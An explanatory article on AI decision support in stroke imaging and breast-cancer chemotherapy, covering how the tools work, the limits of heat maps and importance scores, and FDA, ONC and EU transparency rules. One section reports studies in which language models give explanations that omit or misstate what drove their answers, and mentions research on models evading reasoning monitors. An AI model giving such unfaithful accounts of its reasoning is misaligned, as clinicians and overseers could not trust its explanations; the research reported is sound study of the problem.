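# Transparency, clinical judgment and responsibility when AI helps decide medical treatment

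## How AI takes part in a stroke or chemotherapy decision

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help doctors choose treatments. These programs, known as decision support, may report a finding on a scan, estimate a risk or recommend a drug, while a human clinician formally makes the decision. Doctors have used simpler versions, such as risk calculators and computerised guidelines, for decades. Many newer systems instead learn from large collections of examples, and their users often cannot follow how they produce an output. Clinicians, philosophers and lawyers have therefore argued over how transparent these systems can be, what a doctor's clinical judgment still adds, and who is responsible when a decision that drew on both turns out badly.

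The answers depend a good deal on the decision. Software now reads stroke patients' brain scans and helps choose drug treatment for cancer, but it is used at different points in the two decisions and under very different conditions.

### From the brain scan to the removal of the clot

In an ischaemic stroke, the most common kind, a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain and the tissue there begins to die. If the clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries, the blockage is called a large vessel occlusion. Doctors can try to dissolve the clot with a drug, or pull it out through a catheter, a thin tube threaded through the arteries to the brain. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) lists pulling the clot out, called thrombectomy, as a standard treatment for these patients.

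Delay makes stroke treatment less effective. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled trial data on patients whose doctors had restored blood flow. Each extra hour before blood flow was restored lowered the share who regained functional independence by about 5 percentage points.

The first step is a plain CT scan of the head, ideally within 25 minutes of arrival, mainly to rule out bleeding, which a clot-dissolving drug would make worse. The same scan shows early damage, which doctors grade with the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score, or ASPECTS. They start at 10, the score for an undamaged brain, and subtract a point for each of ten regions that looks abnormal. Software can now produce this score automatically. A single point can change whether the guideline recommends thrombectomy. For example,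 an 85-year-old who arrives ten hours after the stroke began and meets the other criteria is covered by the recommendation with a score of 6 but not with a 5. With that much damage, that long after the stroke began, the recommendation covers only people under 80.

The patient then has a CT angiogram, for which staff inject a dye that makes the arteries show up bright. An occlusion appears as a vessel that stops short. The best-known type of stroke AI receives these images from the scanner and checks them for a missing stretch of artery. If it finds one, it alerts the stroke team, often on their phones and often before a radiologist has opened the scan.

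Some patients also have a CT perfusion scan, particularly those who arrive late. The scanner images the brain again and again while a dose of dye washes through, and software estimates from the rise and fall in brightness how much blood each small volume of tissue receives. Morelli, Spallazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CT Perfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, set out the calculation. The program has one curve for the dye arriving in an artery, AIF(t), and one for the dye in the tissue, C(t). What it needs is a third quantity that nobody can measure directly: R(t), the fraction of dye that would still be in the tissue at time t after an idealised instant injection. The three belong together by an operation called convolution:

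C(t) = AIF(t) ⊗ R(t)

The tissue curve is the arterial curve after the small vessels have spread it out over time. The program has to reverse this process to recover R(t) from the two noisy curves. The height of R(t) gives the blood flow, and the time when it peaks, Tmax, indicates how late the blood arrives.

The software then uses two thresholds to turn the numbers into a map. Where flow is below 30% of normal, it counts the tissue as core, meaning it is probably already dead. Where Tmax exceeds 6 seconds, the tissue is short of blood. RAPID, a widely used package, colours the core pink and the under-supplied region green, as *Qualitative versus automatic evaluation of CT perfusion parameters in acute posterior circulation ischaemic stroke* describes. The difference between the two volumes is the penumbra, the tissue that treatment might still save.

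DEFUSE-3, one of the trials that established late thrombectomy, enrolled patients with a core under 70 mL, an under-supplied volume more than 1.8 times the core, and a difference between the two of more than 15 mL. A patient with 20 mL of core inside 80 mL of under-supplied tissue would qualify (ratio 4, difference 60 mL). If the core were 50 mL instead, the ratio would be 1.6, which is too low to qualify.

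These volumes are estimates. Morelli and colleagues stress that different programs can produce different maps from the same raw data because each handles noise and late-arriving dye differently. The choice of software could therefore change the result for a patient close to a cut-off. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that low blood flow predicts tissue death but doesn't prove it. They also do not require a perfusion scan in the first six hours, because two of the early trials succeeded without one and requiring it might exclude people who would benefit.

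In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (2025), Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues evaluated one stroke package across the national health service. They report that nearly three-quarters of English stroke patients first reach the nearest hospital that can give the clot-dissolving drug. Most of these hospitals cannot perform a thrombectomy and have no specialist in brain imaging. A doctor there has to decide whether to transfer the patient. In a large American registry that Prabhakaran and colleagues cite, patients eligible for thrombectomy spent a median of 132 minutes in the first hospital before transfer. The recommended maximum is 120 minutes.

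An early alert is meant to shorten that wait. NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* describes an 83-year-old woman who collapsed at home one weekend. Doctors in Reading scanned her on arrival with AI support, and 25 minutes after reaching the emergency department she was in an ambulance to Oxford, where a team removed the clot. This sequence is typical of what the software is meant to support, though the account comes from a press release, which is likely to feature a success.

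At the receiving hospital, a specialist examines the images and the patient, then decides whether to treat. The case for treatment is strong for most eligible patients but weaker when the scan already shows a large area of damage. In the trials of such patients, 19.5% became functionally independent after thrombectomy, compared with 7.5% after drugs alone. Prabhakaran and colleagues call it essential to discuss the family's values and expectations whenever possible.

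All of this is ordinary practice in England, where NHS England rolled out AI decision support to every stroke centre in summer 2024. NICE, which advises the health service on which technologies to adopt, allows the use of e-Stroke (from the Oxford company Brainomix), RapidAI and Viz while researchers gather more evidence. Under its conditions, a healthcare professional must review the output, and hospitals should keep their existing procedures for reporting scans. e-Stroke has a separate module for each of the damage score, the occlusion and the perfusion map described above. Aidoc, CINA-LVO and JLK-LVO are other commercial products for finding occlusions.

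### How the software learns, and how often it is right

DRZE's *AI in Neuromedicine*, a January 2026 overview from a German reference centre for bioethics, divides AI into two types. In the older type, programmers write the rules themselves, for instance as a decision tree, and can in principle predict and understand what the program will do. This approach fails for images, because nobody can write down every rule for what a blocked artery looks like. The newer type, which includes neural networks, learns from examples.

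A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It multiplies the brightness values of a scan by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, until the last layer produces a single number, say 0.83 for "probably a blocked artery". The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Developers then feed in thousands of scans that experts have labelled. After each batch, a procedure measures how far the outputs were from the labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can tell blocked arteries from open ones, even in new scans if the training went well.

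Nobody wrote the rule that the network applies, and nobody can point to it, because it is spread across a vast number of weights. That makes the network a black box, a system whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Secrecy or technical complexity can have the same effect. The perfusion calculation is different, at least in the methods that Morelli and colleagues describe, because people wrote its equations and a specialist can study them. Stroke software packages combine it with neural networks, and the whole package is called AI.

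Three figures describe how well an occlusion detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real occlusions that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of occlusion-free scans that don't trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is the figure a doctor needs when an alert arrives. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends on how common occlusions are among the people scanned.

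Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people, of whom 100 have an occlusion, with software that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Occlusion | No occlusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alert | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half the alerts are false, although the software is "90% accurate" on both counts. The absence of an alert is more reliable. Of the 820 scans without an alert, 810, or almost 99%, are free of an occlusion. In the other 10, the software missed a blocked artery.

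The numbers in the example are close to those in published studies. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package for detecting anterior circulation large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* reports 89.6% sensitivity and 90.4% specificity for JLK-LVO in 796 patients, 24.3% of whom had an occlusion. At that rate, about three alerts in four would be correct. But everyone in the study had an ischaemic stroke, whereas ambulances also bring in people whose symptoms turn out to have another cause. In a Dutch study of 1,039 people with suspected stroke, which Prabhakaran and colleagues cite, only 12% had a large vessel occlusion in the front part of the brain's circulation, which is much nearer to the example's 10%.

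Pooled results show somewhat fewer false alerts. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 10,937 patients, found 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At those rates, the same 1,000 scans would produce 87 true alerts, 45 false alerts and 13 missed occlusions, so about two in three alerts would be correct.

Results vary widely around the average. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of four commercial systems, gives sensitivities from 78% to 97% for the largest arteries, and performance varies considerably with the clot's position. It also describes a comparison in which Aidoc and RapidAI missed between 22% and 26% of occlusions, but the sample of 50 patients was too small to rank the two products. Published figures call for caution in general because, as *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for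 large vessel occlusion detection* notes, a hospital's own patients may differ from those in the study.

Developers choose the score at which the program sends an alert. A lower threshold catches more occlusions but causes more false alarms. A false alarm takes up a specialist's time, but a missed occlusion can leave a patient without a thrombectomy if the doctors assume that no alert means no occlusion.

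### From the diagnosis to the drug regimen

Cancer treatment decisions allow more time than stroke decisions. In early breast cancer, a pathologist examines the tumour under a microscope and reports its type, its grade (how abnormal the cells look), whether it has reached the lymph nodes and whether hormones drive its growth. A surgeon removes the tumour. The remaining question is whether a few cells have already spread and could grow into new tumours years later. No scan can show these cells, so chemotherapy after surgery is a precaution in case they exist.

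In an invented example, 12 of 100 women with a certain tumour would relapse within ten years without chemotherapy, and chemotherapy would prevent a third of those relapses. If all 100 are treated, four benefit, eight relapse anyway, and 88 go through months of treatment although they would not have relapsed without it. Nobody can tell which group a woman belongs to when the decision is made.

If the patient is to have chemotherapy, the oncologist must choose a regimen, a set combination of drugs with doses and a schedule. Regimens differ in strength and in the harm they do. For example, anthracyclines can damage the heart, and taxanes can damage the nerves of the hands and feet, so the choice depends partly on the patient's other illnesses and her work. In many hospitals a tumour board, a regular meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists, discusses the case and recommends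 a treatment. The oncologist then makes the final decision with the patient.

Gene-expression scores help doctors estimate risk, and two such tests are established in breast cancer care. Oncotype DX measures the activity of 21 genes in the tumour and combines them by a fixed formula into a score from 0 to 100. MammaPrint uses 70 genes and sorts tumours into low and high risk. Oncotype DX is trusted largely because of TAILORx, a large randomised trial in women with hormone-sensitive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Women with scores from 11 to 25 did about as well on hormone treatment alone as on hormone treatment plus chemotherapy, although some women of 50 or under seemed to benefit from the chemotherapy. A fixed formula like this is decision support, though few people would call it AI, and it has probably spared more women chemotherapy than any neural network has.

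Other programs apply neural networks to digital images of the pathologist's slides. Paige Prostate, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2021, marks areas of a prostate biopsy that look cancerous. ArteraAI Prostate, authorised in 2025, estimates the patient's long-term outlook from the biopsy image and clinical data. Doctors use these outputs, like a gene score, when reasoning about treatment, though neither program picks a chemotherapy drug.

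Guideline-based recommenders help oncologists choose a treatment regimen. The simplest ones belong to the older type of system that DRZE describes. The oncologist enters the cancer's stage, the tumour markers and earlier treatments, and the system applies written rules to find the options that a guideline supports. Elsevier's ClinicalPath is one such product. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which the company later withdrew, was a more ambitious attempt to rank treatments for individual patients.

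The newest kind of AI in these decisions is the large language model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or strictly the next fragment of a word. The model produces whole paragraphs by repeating this prediction, and further training on examples and ratings of good answers makes it follow instructions. It does not look up a guideline unless someone supplies one or connects it to a search tool. Most systems pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers.

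Researchers have mostly tested these models by comparing their recommendations with a tumour board's decisions. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, which covers cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, tested four models on 107 cases, running the test four times. GPT-4o agreed with the board most often in the first run, at 72.9%, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across all four runs, at 72.4% compared with 64.3% for GPT-4o, so the first run alone would have given the wrong ranking.

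Earlier results vary even more. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 15 language-model studies. Agreement was 16% for an old version of ChatGPT on ten breast cancer cases, and 90% for a later version on 20 cases in another study. Access to guidelines may explain some of the differences. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, a general model with access to the guidelines agreed with the board more often than a specialised medical model without them. The two models also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the guidelines alone.

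Agreement between models and doctors also depends on how specific the decision is. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations With Locally Run Large Language Models* describes a test on 17 patients in a working tumour board, whose members saw the models' suggestions only after making their own decision. One model matched the board's decision on whether to aim for a cure or for relief of symptoms in 16 cases, but matched its first-line treatment in only 6. The other model matched the aim in 10 cases and the treatment in 7. In one case the board improved its plan because a model's suggestions included a follow-up examination that nobody had yet carried out.

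Agreement with the tumor board is a weak measure of a model's advice, since the board may be wrong and a model that differs from it may have found a reasonable alternative. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* calls for prospective studies of decision quality and patient outcomes before hospitals consider routine use. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but they need the same studies.

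### Where the two decisions differ

The most obvious difference between the two decisions is how much time doctors have. A stroke team has minutes, and any delay to question the software's output makes treatment less effective. An oncologist usually has days or weeks, which is enough time to order another test, ask a colleague or give the patient time to think at home.

The outputs also differ in how easily a doctor can check them. An occlusion alert refers to something visible, so a doctor who can read an angiogram can open the images and see whether the artery stops. But the hospitals that most need the alert tend to lack such a doctor. A perfusion volume is harder to verify, because nobody can look at a scan and see 20 mL of dead tissue. Morelli and colleagues advise reading the perfusion map together with the plain scan, the angiogram and the patient's condition.

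Doctors have nothing they can look at to check an estimate of cancer recurrence. Even ten years later, a woman who had chemotherapy and stayed well cannot know whether it saved her or whether she never needed it. Doctors can compare a recommended regimen with a guideline, but experts disagree on some questions. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios of early breast cancer* had to use votes as its standard, with 61 to 69 specialists voting on each of 81 questions.

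Patients' values usually matter less in the stroke decision than in the chemotherapy decision. Almost every stroke patient wants to avoid disability, and thrombectomy often works. In DEFUSE-3, it left one more patient independent for every 3.6 treated. The patient's values seldom change that decision, except when the damage is already large and survival may mean a life the person would not have wanted. In the invented breast cancer example, chemotherapy helps 4 women in 100, and a woman can reasonably accept or refuse months of sickness for that chance. A program that turns "4 in 100" into "chemotherapy recommended" applies a cut-off that someone chose without asking her.

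## What can and cannot be made transparent in medical AI

When an oncologist tells a woman that a program recommends chemotherapy, she could ask who chose the program's cut-off for recommending it and on what evidence, and the oncologist could probably find out. She could also ask how the program arrived at her own risk estimate, but if a neural network produced it, perhaps nobody can tell her. People who call for transparent medical AI usually want answers to both questions, but a company can answer the first simply by publishing what it knows.

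### Why users cannot follow a system

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons why people cannot understand an algorithm. A company may keep it secret, a user may lack the technical training to read it, or it may be too complex for even an expert with full access to understand.

A law can force a company to disclose how its system works, and a plain summary can make up for some of a reader's lack of technical training, but neither does much about the system's complexity. If the maker of a clot detector published every weight in its neural network, doctors would learn almost nothing from them, though competitors would learn a great deal.

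Many products are opaque for more than one reason. Anyone can look up the usual thresholds behind a perfusion map. A specialist can also work through the equation, but the doctor on duty at night in a small hospital probably can't, so whether the map is a black box depends partly on who is looking at it. Vendors also tend not to disclose some of the noise handling that makes their maps differ.

### What different people need to know

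Documentation covers which patients the training data came from, how the developers tested the system, how often it was right and where it did badly. Developers can record all this without knowing how the system reaches its outputs. An interpretable model is more transparent because a person can follow its actual calculation, as with a short decision tree or a sum of a few weighted measurements. An explanation of one output describes why the system flagged a particular patient's scan or ranked one regimen above another for that patient.

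People also use "transparency" for a record that lets someone trace an error afterwards. Suppose a patient's blocked artery goes unnoticed for three hours. The record may show that the scanner never sent the angiogram to the software, or that the alert went to the phone of someone who was off duty. Investigators can establish either fact without knowing the weights of the software's neural network. If the record shows that the network received a good scan and raised no alert, they know that it missed the clot, but not why.

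Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, divide explanations into two levels. The first explains how a system reaches its conclusions in general, for example which inputs carry most weight across all patients. The second explains which features mattered for one patient's prediction. They compare AI with laboratory tests, where doctors know the chemistry in general but cannot explain an individual result. So medicine has long accepted tools that can be explained only in general. The comparison is slightly too favourable to AI, because people understand the chemistry of a blood test independently of the test, whereas a ranking of a network's inputs only describes behaviour that nobody designed.

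| Who | What they mainly need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The tool's known limits, and something about this output to check against the patient | Before acting |
| Patient | The part the software played and the main grounds for the recommendation | Before agreeing to treatment |
| Hospital | Performance in patients like its own, and notice of updates | Before buying and during use |
| Regulator | Full documentation of data, tests and changes | Before and after the product reaches the market |
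| Court | The software version, inputs, outputs and what staff did | After harm |

Much of this does not require explaining individual outputs. Amann and colleagues ask that a doctor seeking a patient's consent at least be able to describe what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor can describe these things even if the system is a complete black box.

### From a published formula to a language model

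Oncotype DX, the gene-expression score for breast cancer, comes close to an interpretable model. Paik, Shak and colleagues published the formula in *A Multigene Assay to Predict Recurrence of Tamoxifen-Treated, Node-Negative Breast Cancer* (2004). The laboratory measures 16 cancer-related genes against 5 reference genes and combines most of them into groups. The raw score is:

0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × oestrogen group + 1.04 × proliferation group + 0.10 × invasion group + 0.05 × CD68 − 0.08 × GSTM1 − 0.07 × BAG1

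The final step converts the raw score to a scale from 0 to 100 by calculating 20 × (raw score − 6.7). Each extra unit of measured gene activity represents roughly a doubling. The proliferation genes are active when cells divide, and above a minimum set in the formula, one extra unit for that group adds 20 × 1.04, or about 21 points. That would raise a woman's score from 10 to 31, past the range of 11 to 25 in which the TAILORx trial tested leaving out chemotherapy. An oncologist can use the formula to find out exactly why a tumour scored 31, but trials are needed to determine whether that score should lead to chemotherapy.

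A clot detector has no formula simple enough for a person to follow, but its maker can document its sensitivity and log every alert. A doctor who can read an angiogram doesn't need such a formula, because she can check the artery herself. Other doctors have only the alert and any marking the software adds to the image.

A language model that writes a case for a regimen produces far more explanation than the other three tools, in fluent medical prose, but it is also the hardest to document. Developers of the large general models publish little about their training text, and they change or withdraw versions. A useful record would have to include the exact text the oncologist entered, any guideline the system retrieved, the model version, and the answer itself, which might differ if the oncologist asked again.

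The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build only interpretable models where the stakes are high. She objected to post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after a black box has given its output. She reasoned that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, it would be an equivalent model and could replace it. She also held that interpretable models usually perform about as well as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful variables.

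Amann and colleagues accept that a model's own calculation generally explains its output more accurately than an approximation does. But they report that traditional methods perform worse than neural networks in many uses, and they think approximations probably have some value. Much of this dispute is about the kind of data. Rudin's argument works well for a recurrence estimate based on age, tumour grade and a few genes, but not for raw angiograms, because nobody has written a short formula that finds clots in them. Rudin's own group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. These are easier to follow, but the comparison still uses features that the network learned for itself. For now, a hospital that wants a clot detector will generally have to accept a black box and a post hoc explanation.

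### How heat maps and importance scores are made

Developers were the first to benefit from post hoc explanations. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai Hospital that used X-rays to distinguish high-risk from lower-risk patients. It performed very well there but failed badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for the hospital's high-risk intensive-care patients. An explanation method can expose this kind of shortcut before a product reaches patients, if it highlights the edge of the film instead of the lungs.

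For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the regions that contributed most to the output. One simple way to make one is to cover a small patch of the scan, run the network again, note how far the score falls, and repeat this across the whole image. Other methods use the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, applies the gradient deeper inside the network. An image network passes the scan through layers of filters, and each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids of a late layer, A₁, A₂ and so on. For each grid Aₖ it calculates how strongly the final score depends on the grid's values and averages the result into a single weight, αₖ. The map is then:

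map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only regions that raise the score remain. The program stretches the resulting small grid over the scan and colours it.

The stretching limits what a heat map can show. If the grid has 14 cells on each side and the scan is 230 mm across, each cell is about 16 mm wide. The middle cerebral artery, a common site of large clots, is about 3 mm wide. At that resolution, the map can show a doctor the right part of the brain, but not that the artery stops.

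Feature-importance scores do a similar job for tables of data. SHAP, the best-known method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In an invented example, a model estimates a 10% recurrence risk for the average patient. For one woman, it estimates 14% given only her age, 20% given only her tumour grade, and 30% given both. Age adds 4 percentage points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 7. Grade adds 10 or 16, so its score is 13. The two scores add up to the 20-point difference between the woman's estimated risk and the average patient's.

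A model usually needs every input, so calculating its estimate "given only her age" means filling in the grade from other patients. Some of the resulting combinations may never occur in a real person, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. The scores describe the model, not the disease. A score of 13 for grade means that grade raised the estimate, but the estimate could still be wrong.

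### Whether these explanations match the computation

A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change beyond recognition. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method people liked for its crisp pictures, hardly did. These maps largely traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge filter would without any network.

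Yona and Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of these results might come from the choice of tasks and not from the methods. Even without that objection, passing the test proves little, because a map that changes when the network's weights are randomized may still explain the intact network poorly.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps located the abnormality, whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, and whether separately trained networks produced similar maps. Every method failed at least one test.

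A year later, *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) measured how well the maps from seven methods overlapped with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. A clot is also a small target, but the figures for X-rays can't be assumed to hold for angiograms.

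A map's overlap with a radiologist's outline does not fully measure how faithfully the map describes the network. If a map misses the diseased area, the method may have described the network badly, or it may have correctly described a network that relies on something irrelevant, like the one at Mount Sinai. The doctor cannot tell which from the map alone. Even a map that highlights the right region does not show how the network used that region. Rudin illustrated this with a photograph of a husky, for which the maps explaining "husky" and "flute" looked nearly the same.

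*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a further limit on importance scores. It applies to SHAP and related methods whose scores add up to the model's output and combine linearly across models. When the model is sufficiently flexible, as neural networks are, these scores can be no better than guesswork for inferring how the output would respond if a feature changed. The researchers found that changing the feature and rerunning the model often works better. An oncologist could do this to check whether a patient's age drove a recommendation, if the software lets her edit the input.

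### The reasons a language model gives

Language models can generate explanations of their answers, either after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. They generate these explanations by predicting text, just as they generate the answers, and nothing in that process guarantees that an explanation describes the computation behind the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

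Newer models write long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. An oncologist gives a model much the same kind of hint if she mentions in her question that a senior colleague prefers one regimen.

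Researchers can sometimes compare a model's stated reasoning with the computation that produced its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the activity inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when the researchers asked how, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

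In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues changed individual facts in medical exam questions, such as a symptom or the patient's sex, and measured which changes affected a model's answer. They then compared those facts with the ones the model's explanation presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

However, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered some evidence in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it. The text is then part of the computation, like working written out on paper. A complicated regimen choice may be such a task, but a familiar one that the model can answer at once probably isn't. Several companies also show users only a summary of the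 reasoning and keep the full text secret.

All the models in these experiments are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The basic difficulty does not depend on those percentages, because a good argument for a regimen is not necessarily a true account of why the model chose it. An oncologist can check whether a cited trial exists, whether it enrolled patients like hers, and whether the guideline recommends the drug at this stage. But she cannot tell from the text whether anything else influenced the model's choice. To test that, she would have to change the facts of the case and ask the model again several times, because its answers also vary by chance.

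### Which tools the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded decision support software from that category if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from laboratory tests and sensors. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a clinical trial. It must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. And the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

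The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, applies these criteria to dozens of examples. Clot detectors and perfusion packages are devices because they analyse CT images. A stroke program that does not analyse images can also be a device. One of the FDA's examples uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger centre, and it is a device because it directs an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

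How much a program discloses can determine whether medical device law applies to it. For example, a program might rank approved cancer drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The FDA does not count it as a device as long as the oncologist has time to assess the studies and the program identifies its inputs, explains how its makers selected the studies, provides the full reports with a summary of their strength, and points out which studies most closely match the patient. A program that ranks depression treatments in almost the same way is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. The cancer program would also lose its exemption if it analyzed the pathologist's digital slides itself.

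The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, but the FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. Many chemotherapy decisions have several reasonable answers, so a program that names one regimen could still count as a device. Another law firm, Covington, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved the rule on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still has not defined "time-critical".

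The two routes give doctors different information. The maker of a stroke detector has to satisfy the FDA about its performance, but the doctor may learn nothing about why it flagged a scan. The oncologist receives the sources behind a ranking whose quality the FDA has not checked.

Language models fit this scheme badly. They can cite guidelines and trials for an oncologist to read, but the experiments on stated reasons suggest that a model's explanation may not identify what influenced its recommendation. One of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, counts as a device partly because the doctor cannot learn which key variables influenced the program's recommendation.

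In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. FDA officials describe a possible approach that borrows from the way doctors train and qualify, in which benchmark tests would be followed by confirmation in clinical use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper, which is not even draft guidance, does not settle which generative tools count as devices. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

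The paper also suggests that developers of general language models could voluntarily submit files about their models to the FDA. A company building a medical product on one of these models could then refer to its file, with the developer's permission. This would make the models more transparent to the FDA, though not necessarily to doctors. The comment period closed in October, and *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in mid-November that the FDA was still considering whether it needs a new framework. The American Medical Association wants laws that require AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

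### The disclosure rule for health records

Until now a separate US rule has required some of that disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the electronic health-record software that hospitals and doctors must use to receive full Medicare payments. Developers who supplied predictive tools with certified software had to provide a "model card", a standard description of details such as the tool's purpose, training data and tested performance. The rule covered AI-based tools, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, but only when they came as part of certified software. A stroke package that a hospital bought separately could fall outside it.

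ONC's final HTI-5 rule, which appeared in October 2026 and takes effect on December 28, removes the model-card duties and related risk-management duties, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC cited reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the rule.

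Low readership among doctors is weak evidence that the cards were useless. The natural readers of a description of training data are the hospital's purchasing and safety staff, not a doctor with a patient in front of her. Hospitals asked ONC to keep the rule, and TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* lists the American Hospital Association among the objectors. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements. A large hospital group may well get the information, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. ONC may return to AI in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether new transparency duties will follow, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions,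 Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law treats the two cases more alike. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs outside certification, whether or not it analyses an image. The AI Act classes AI that needs such certification as high-risk. A chemotherapy recommender sold to inform treatment decisions would therefore face the same duties as a clot detector. A general chatbot that an oncologist consults might not face them, because its maker does not offer it as a medical product.

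The EU AI Act's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system’s output and use it appropriately". The deployer is the organisation or professional using the system, which in medicine is usually a hospital. Developers must supply clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. A separate article requires the system to record those logs automatically. They must be kept for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. Six months is short for reviewing a treatment decision, because breast cancer may return years after the decision about chemotherapy.

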